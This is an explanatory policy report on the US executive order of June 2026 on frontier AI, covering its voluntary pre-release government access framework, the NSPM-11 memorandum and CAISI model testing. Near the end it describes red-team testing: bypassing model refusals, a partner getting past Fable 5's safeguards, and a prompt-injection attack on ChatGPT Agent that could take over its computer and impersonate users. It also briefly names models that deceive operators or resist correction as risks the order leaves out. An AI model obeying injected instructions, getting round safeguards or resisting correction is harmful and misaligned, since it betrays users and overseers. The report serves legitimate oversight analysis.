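The White House shared a draft with companies on Tuesday, May 19. On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the following afternoon. It called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn’t like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

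David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in March, had called the president that morning. Cai, Haslett and Wendler report in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (2026) that Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week and that White House officials thought he supported it. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews would slow innovation and help China. The night before, he had also raised the concern that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory.

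The Washington Post reported last-minute calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as well as Sacks, and Semafor named the same three men. Musk denied having stopped the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Four people familiar with the planning told Politico the reason was that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony at such short notice. This might explain why Trump would move the ceremony, but not why he complained about the order's text. Sacks's call is the best-supported cause, since a senior White House official and two other people described it to Politico.

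### The leaked draft and the signed order

Politico published the draft on May 22, and Gizmodo reproduced it in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft has the same title and five sections as the order in the Federal Register.

| Part of the order | Leaked draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: purpose | Credits US leadership partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation" | Same, apart from minor edits |
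| Section 2: cyber defence | Deadlines of 30 and 60 days for agencies; a vulnerability clearinghouse under the Treasury | Same, apart from minor edits |
| Section 3, opening: agencies to consult | Includes the director of NIST | Includes the Secretary of Commerce, "through" the director of NIST |
| Section 3(a): classified benchmark | NSA director determines which models it covers | Same |
| Section 3(b): early access | Voluntary, for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
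| Section 3(c): licensing | Section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | Same, word for word |
| Section 4: crime | Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to hack | Same |
| Section 5: closing clauses | Standard text | Same, apart from minor edits |

The comparison supports Pompilio's description of the two texts as "nearly identical" in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Lawfare, 2026). It also confirms that the licensing clause was already in the May draft, as Lennett wrote in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Lennett's word "forbids" is slightly too strong for either version, since the clause only specifies that section 3 does not authorise a licensing scheme. The Washington Post had also obtained a draft and found the signed order largely the same apart from the shorter preview, according to GigaLaw's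 *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the original draft had a mandatory 90-day review, formal authority for the government to evaluate models, and reporting requirements for developers, but none of these are in the leaked text. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) wrongly presents the clause forbidding a new licensing scheme as new. The draft Sacks had helped to stop contained the same clause, yet he praised the order for it on the day of the signing, as NewsBusters reports in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

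The mistake may be innocent. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who credited Sacks with securing a voluntary framework while others were pushing for a mandatory one, and who said that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the licensing language. If the source is right, both points must have been won before May 21, because both are in the leaked draft. Officials may well have discussed or even drafted a mandatory review earlier in the month, but Trump did not turn one down on May 21.

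Accounts of the 90-day period also varied. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the version companies saw on May 19 asked them to provide models voluntarily "at least 90 days" before release, but the leaked draft sets 90 days as the maximum.

### How 90 days became 30

The number changed between the cancelled ceremony and the night of June 1, probably near the end of that period. Before May 21, industry officials had unsuccessfully asked the White House to cut the window to 14 days. On May 29, TechCentral.ie quoted a senior official as saying that the version Trump had put off was "still on the table" and that a clause might change.

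WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the final days before the signing. Officials worked through the weekend of May 30. On Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough industry support and approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order that day without a ceremony.

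The shorter window makes a practical difference. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, acknowledged that a company that waited 90 days would release its model later than a rival that did not take part. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who said that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every model were covered and every developer allowed the full review period, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

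### Who wanted what

The senior officials who spoke to Politico described three camps in the White House. Sacks wanted the least intervention, and Semafor reported that officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office were sympathetic to the industry's case. This put Hassett, who had talked of drug approvals, at odds with people in his own council. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared the models would reach China. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position, favouring voluntary early access. Cairncross tried to find wording that both companies and security officials could accept.

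Agencies also competed to do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, which said in early May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The intelligence agencies also wanted to lead, according to a Washington Post account that Kahn cites in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), and some in the industry preferred them. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber expertise found in parts of the national security establishment. The final text made the Secretary of Commerce one of the officials to consult, but left the NSA to decide which models to cover.

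The companies were also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting, while Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly had reservations. A senior official told Politico that all the companies had promised to comply with the May version. If so, the industry objected less to sharing models than to how long the government could keep them and what a later president might do with the arrangement.

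### Security, lobbying, voters or China

The timing and the order's text suggest a real security concern. Plans for government vetting followed Mythos within weeks, and the order covers only cyber risks like those Mythos had demonstrated, not the weapons risks in the Action Plan. Most of its instructions concern defending government networks and critical infrastructure. The government also had its own interest in early access. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Nextgov that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, according to Tech Policy Press.

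Security does not explain everything officials did. According to press reports, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but Kahn found that it did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI when the company widened access to the comparable GPT-5.5. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have contributed to this difference, although Anthropic had also restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI from the start.

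Lobbying explains the delay and the shorter window, and perhaps the licensing clause if Axios's source is right, but it does not explain the decision to issue an order. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded in the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. CSIS took nearly the opposite view, arguing that the order showed that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance with as few restraints as possible, were still in charge. Cooksey's reading fits the two weeks after May 21 better, but CSIS's fits the whole period since Hassett's interview, during which a possible licence became a request. Some of the lobbying also favoured an order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the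 White House that their models were only getting more powerful and that it could not put off a framework forever.

The evidence that public opinion influenced the decision is weaker. In the week of the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, then published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The order neither requires testing nor lets the government block models. It also has nothing on jobs, schools or data centres, which concern many voters more directly. The coming midterm elections may have made inaction look risky, but WIRED's account of the order's revival mentions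 aides and companies, not voters. The administration also had a legislative motive. In early May, The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that such orders could help it win votes in Congress for its national AI framework.

Almost everyone in the dispute cited China, so the rivalry alone cannot explain who prevailed. Sacks and Trump argued that reviews would make the United States lose its lead, while Hegseth and Michael wanted restrictions to keep American models out of Chinese hands. Bessent wanted the matter settled partly because he hoped to explore a similar framework for advanced AI with China. According to WIRED, those talks had been on hold until the administration decided its domestic policy.

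## What does the executive order of June 2026 ask of developers?

Executive Order 14409 requires nothing of AI developers. All its deadlines bind federal officials, and section 3, which covers frontier models, directed those officials to design a process that developers may choose to use. A developer that takes part can find out whether its model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose which organisations receive it next.

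### Government networks, the clearinghouse and criminal enforcement

Section 2 directs officials to protect computer systems, and most of its deadlines fell on July 2, 30 days after the signing. One result came early, on June 10, when CISA issued a binding directive on how civilian agencies decide which software flaws to fix first. Agencies must now consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control an attack would give them, rather than rely mainly on fixed severity scores. Biometric Update calls the directive the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies since the order.

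Two provisions of section 2 involve developers. CISA must help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but no developer has to supply them. The Treasury must form its vulnerability clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't interfere with each other's work, confirm that the flaws are real, and prioritize fixes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) compares the clearinghouse to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

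Companies that join would hand over sensitive information. The order does not settle whether the public could obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, or whether the government could use it in enforcement, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new offence.

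### The classified benchmark

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to play a meaningful part because so much of the government's technical expertise is there, but the order does not name CAISI.

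The director of the NSA makes the final decision, but the wording leaves some doubt about which decision that is. The Federal Register text gives the director "such a determination" immediately after a sentence about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take the words to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes them to mean that the director does both.

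If the director both writes the standard and judges each model against it, nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

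Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the criteria are also not subject to the public comment that federal standards usually go through. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company will need staff with security clearances to follow the details. The order contains no procedure for contesting a designation.

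Latham & Watkins predicted that the federal definition would not cover many more models than state laws whose threshold is 10^26 training operations. The firm based this on the administration's dislike of regulation, and it may be right about the number. It is less certain that the federal definition and the state laws will cover the same models, because training computation is only a loose guide to cyber capability.

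### What a developer may do

The voluntary framework first lets a developer ask the government whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model. Officials presumably need some access to the model to answer, but the order does not mention access at this stage.

Once a model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order doesn't define "access", which could mean anything from an account for sending the model questions to a copy of its weights. It also doesn't specify what the access is for. The clause doesn't mention testing, though that is an obvious use and commentators usually call the period a review. Theo Bearman, a researcher whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, wants agencies to evaluate the model during this time and use it to strengthen their own defences.

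Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how officials may use and disclose what they receive. These requirements address fears a developer might reasonably have, such as hackers stealing the model from a government network, an official leaking it, or an agency using it for work the developer never agreed to. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could itself attract malicious actors. It also expected participants to face more probing questions about how they built their models and what data they used.

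The order leaves the terms of these protections to the framework. Since the order itself creates no enforceable rights, a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House announced it had finished the framework by the deadline but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies were to see the details. The order does not require publication, and the framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

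Finally, the developer can work with the government to select trusted partners, which receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for choosing them, which matters commercially because a bank or software company with early access can fix its systems before its competitors can. Ropes & Gray warned of a tiered system in which certain companies get the most capable models first. Axios found it unclear whether a foreign government could qualify. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

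Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a new AI model. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 to forbid a release, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days after the signing.

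### When the 30 days begin and end

The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model. Latham & Watkins pointed out the day after the signing that the government would therefore get access earlier than under a rule based on public release. News reports, including those by DW and Forlini, often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release.

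Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to several banks and power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 15. It could give the government access from September 1, which is 30 days before the banks and power companies and 75 days before the public. Under the mistaken reading, which counts the 30 days back from the public release, the government would get access on October 16, which is 15 days after the banks and power companies.

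| Date in the example | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 1 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | The developer, whether to ask; the NSA director, where the threshold lies and probably whether the model passes it |
| September 1 | The government gets access | The developer, whether and when; the framework sets the terms |
| September | Officials test or use the model | Officials, within the agreed terms |
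| By October 1 | The developer and the government select trusted partners | Both; the order has no rule for disagreements |
| October 1 | Trusted partners get the model | The developer |
| November 15 | The public gets the model | The developer |

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that opened the model on September 20 would give the government 11 days and still be within the order's terms. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partner release and the public release, and a developer may never release the model publicly. The order also doesn't address a developer that skips the partner stage and releases the model directly to the public, although the developer and the government could agree to count back from the public release date.

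OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready, to a small group of partners on June 26 and to the public on July 9. A 30-day window under the order would have closed on June 26, 13 days before most customers could use the model.

### If the developer declines or the tests go badly

A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order. It can release its model whenever it likes, and the NSA may never measure it. The Congressional Research Service identifies this as a possible gap in coverage. The public cannot tell how large the gap is. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

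Declining may still hurt a company. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. Ropes & Gray also warns of informal pressure and damage to a company's reputation, especially once its competitors have joined. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials might use the access period to extract concessions. These were lawyers' predictions from the month of the signing, but OpenAI's experience soon gave them some support.

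Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). It released the model more widely after more tests by CAISI and more meetings with officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the result as a green light, though no published rule required OpenAI to wait for one.

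If the tests go badly, the order again leaves the decision to the developer. Officials can tell the company what they found, ask it to fix the problem, or ask it to wait. The order doesn't require the company to respond or define a bad result. A high benchmark score makes a model "covered", which is a reason for early access but doesn't establish that the model is unsafe to release. Bearman recommended that the framework set clear expectations for how companies act on the findings before they pass a model on.

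Good test results do not protect a developer either. Anthropic tested its Fable 5 model with the government and received approval to deploy it, a person close to the company told the Miami Herald. Anthropic released the model on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

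According to the administration, a trusted partner had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The original letter did not depend on Executive Order 14409, so the order's clause on licensing was no defence against it, whether or not the law supported the letter.

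### What the order leaves out

Some of the omissions follow from the order's focus on cyber operations, and others from its voluntary design.

- Biological, chemical and nuclear risks: the benchmark measures cyber capabilities only, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but was poor at hacking, would not be covered.
- Loss of control: the order does not ask whether a model deceives its operators, resists correction or can speed up AI research without human direction.
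- Models for internal use: a developer may ask about any model under development, but the access period counts back from a planned release to partners, and a model that never leaves the company has no such date.
- Later versions: the order does not specify whether an improved version of a covered model needs a new assessment.
- Open models: it has no separate rule for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, although nobody can recall the weights afterwards.
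- Outside evaluators: government agencies run the benchmark, and the order gives independent testers no role.
- Publication: neither the government nor the developer has to publish any result.
- Delay: no official gets the power to postpone a release, however serious the findings.

The order omits internal models, although its text seems broad enough to include them. Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider them explicitly, since companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and may keep some for their own research. The NSA could include such models in its benchmark without a new order, but it would still depend on developers to disclose that the models exist.

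### How it differs from the 2023 order

Section 4.2 of Biden's order (reproduced on GovInfo) began by citing a statute and ordering companies to act, but Executive Order 14409 cites only the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws in general.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; also very large computing clusters | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
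| Duty | Companies must report on training, security, model weights and the results of their own red-team tests | None; developers may ask for a designation, give access and help select trusted partners |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority over agencies; no statute that compels developers |
| Responsible agency | Commerce Department, through BIS | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director decides on coverage |
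| Publicity | Public thresholds; confidential company reports | Classified benchmark and threshold; unpublished framework; no duty to publish results |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

The 2023 order had more legal force, but it required only written information from companies. A developer that joins the 2026 framework lets officials use the model itself, so they can look for problems the developer missed or never tested for. This gives the government better evidence than the 2023 order did, but only about companies that choose to take part.

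A capability test avoids the main weakness of the compute thresholds, but it requires a model far enough along to test, whereas the 2023 duty to report began before training. The 2026 order also has nothing like the 2023 questions about protecting model weights from theft.

### The directive to the national security agencies

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that affects developers mainly as suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces a Biden-era memorandum and applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others that do national security work. The new terms were relevant to much of the industry because the Defense Department had announced agreements in May to use eight AI companies' products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*.

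The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. A company also can't make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Developers often update their models and withdraw old ones, so under this policy a supplier may have to keep a version running for the military after moving its other customers to a new one.

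As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule extends to subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through another firm. Agency heads can create a waiver process, but each waiver can last at most a year, and they must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

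In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz connect these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Nguyen, a former NSA official, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system after the government buys it but not who decides which uses are lawful. The memorandum is also unclear about limits that a company negotiates openly in advance. It plainly rules out a remote shutdown switch, but training a model to refuse certain requests might also "prevent use". Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, questioned how the country would benefit from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

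The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to update their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. This should help companies trying to enter the market, but it also makes each supplier easier to replace.

By the same date, agencies had to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI from theft and from malicious distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The government may share intelligence about threats, help companies vet their staff, run joint red-team exercises and improve the security of data centres. The NSA's AI Security Center has a leading role in this work, so a developer may seek help from the same agency that decides whether its models are covered.

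## How do agencies turn an order into tests and standards?

An instruction in an executive order affects a developer only after an agency has turned it into something the developer can sign, follow or violate. The order usually names a lead official, a deadline and other agencies to consult. The lead agency writes a document, such as a guidance memo, a technical standard or a proposed rule. Someone then has to adopt it, for example by copying its terms into a contract or a testing agreement, but some instructions never reach that stage.

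The choice of lead agency matters because an agency that is only consulted has no veto. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA leads work on the classified benchmark and the Treasury leads work on the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Treasury had to consult NIST on the framework but did not have to follow its advice.

The timing depends largely on whether the agency already has the legal power it needs. Congress had already authorised binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies, so CISA could issue one eight days after Trump signed the order. BIS took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule under Biden's order, and Trump revoked that order before BIS finished the rule.

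### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. A July 2024 supplement applies this advice to generative AI, with 12 categories of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. Developers are not legally required to take any of these actions, and NIST cannot fine those that don't.

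Other institutions can make a NIST document binding, and NIST does not have to enforce it. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, for example, is a guide to protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The version in general use has 110 security requirements. The Defense Department added a contract clause requiring suppliers that hold such information to meet them, and a later rule set up a system for checking that they do. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity terms in its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The government brought its claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

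A standard can have some legal force even without a contract. In a negligence case, a judge or jury may treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute. For example, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's generative AI guidance.

### Neutrality terms in government contracts

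The administration has used contracts most directly to regulate the political slant of the models it buys. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025, the day the AI Action Plan appeared. It covers large language models that agencies buy, and sets two principles for them:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
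- Ideological neutrality: a developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, to write guidance. OMB issued its memorandum, M-26-04, three weeks late, on December 11, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. For an ordinary purchase, an agency must obtain the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its limits, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The agency can ask for more if needed, including information about training and the results of bias tests. The order discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

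New contracts must then require suppliers to comply with the two principles. If a supplier doesn't comply and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole government, proposed a standard clause for AI products. The draft included the neutrality principle but also required suppliers to allow any lawful government use of their models. That requirement goes well beyond the 2025 order and closely resembles what the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic.

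The guidance calls for documents and complaints procedures, but doesn't set a score that a model must reach to count as neutral. This keeps compliance cheap and is probably sensible given how hard political bias is to measure. However, it gives a lot of discretion to the official who reads the complaints. The two principles can also conflict. When the evidence favours one party's position, a truthful answer may look partisan to the other party's supporters.

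The terms apply only to companies that want government customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their products for $1, so the immediate revenue was tiny, although the companies presumably hoped for more later. A purchasing condition can still affect the public, because a developer that sells one model to everybody may find it cheaper to change that model for all its customers than to maintain a separate government version.

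Suppliers can read the neutrality rules in the order and the OMB memorandum before deciding whether to bid, but most developers cannot see the framework that governs early access to frontier models.

### What is known about the August framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, which officials completed by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

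On August 4, officials went over the document with companies at the White House. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts may be right, since Axios described several meetings that day. Nolan also reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

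The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, an official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This is true, but it doesn't justify keeping the framework secret. The government could publish the procedure and the confidentiality terms while withholding the threshold and the test questions.

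Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the August 4 meetings, who told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that:

- is closed-source, meaning that the developer does not release the weights
- has state-of-the-art capabilities
- presents national security risks

The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Its leaked definition of a covered model also differs somewhat from the order's, which covers a model if its cyber capabilities pass the NSA's threshold. The leaked definition is narrower because it leaves out open models, but it could also be broader, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would present a national security risk even if it were poor at hacking. The leaks do not explain how the definition and the classified threshold fit together.

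According to the same report, the framework expressly places no restrictions on open models after their release. Nolan found that companies disagreed about whether this would help them. Developers of open models avoid a review, which may let them catch up with the leaders. But customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan also observed that the framework leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies probably wouldn't have volunteered for an American review anyway.

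Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opens them, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited" in their access. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, so a company would have to restrict its internal use of a model while officials examined it. That would address a risk the order barely covers. But the phrase could just as well refer to government employees, because the surrounding terms concern how the government would store the models.

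Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious flaw, especially one caused by training. The order had seemed to allow earlier contact, since developers can ask about a model still "under development".

Several organisations have tried to get the document published. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that by September 3 federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, and that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of government power, had criticised it. More than 25 groups from the left and right then sent the White House a letter led by two nonprofits, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and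 Technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) is about that letter.

The groups argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Many less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, so their developers may lose little for now. But a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier next year has to plan its security and release date, and decide whether to make its weights open, without knowing the rules that its larger competitors have already seen.

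The framework had not been published by September 10, when CBS News reported on it, or by October 13, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, listed unanswered questions about it. These include who has access to the document and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Which developers have used it

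Google is the clearest candidate. Around October 1 it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and release it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. It also said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. This resembles the order's sequence, in which the government gets the model first, then trusted partners, and finally the public, if at all.

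Early access alone doesn't show whether Google used the August framework or whether the NSA designated the model as covered. Google already had a testing agreement with CAISI and could have given the same access under that agreement. Google later described its approach to the model's safety and security in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The order does not require the government to publish what its own testers found.

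The other known cases of early access came before August 1. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. OpenAI had told the government which partners would join its limited preview of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch (both quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). These cases show how developers and officials worked together before the framework existed, so they aren't evidence of how well it works.

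### Where CAISI came from

The government was testing frontier models through CAISI long before this framework. The Biden administration announced CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, two days after Biden signed his AI order, and placed it within NIST. The institute had no statute of its own, so a later administration could easily change its name and purpose.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had issued only voluntary guidance and had no power to limit anybody. Lutnick told the renamed centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical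 weapons, to assess foreign as well as American AI systems, and to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as joint research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that they also allow testing in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Meta is not among these five companies, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) overlooks it in concluding that every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

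Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The number of companies taking part had changed, as had officials' sense of urgency after Mythos, but the method was still the voluntary signed agreement that the Biden administration had used in 2024.

Within weeks, the Commerce Department's web page announcing the agreements disappeared. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal to Reuters, whose report ARY News published as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The testing evidently continued, because CAISI examined GPT-5.6 in the following weeks.

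### How CAISI tests a model

A developer gives CAISI's staff access to a model, sometimes before release. It may also supply a version with weaker safeguards, or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do separately from how well its safeguards work. A model that refuses to write a program for breaking into a computer may still be capable of writing one, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

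Agencies measure a model's ability by giving it tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as retrieving hidden text from a vulnerable system. They usually give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it take many steps. They also run other models on the same tasks for comparison. They test safeguards and security by attacking the model or the product built around it.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and use a computer for its user, is an example of the second kind of test. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so its team could learn how the system was built, and the team attacked the released product in July 2025. It found two previously unknown flaws. An attacker who combined them with a technique for feeding the agent hidden instructions could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where they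 were logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

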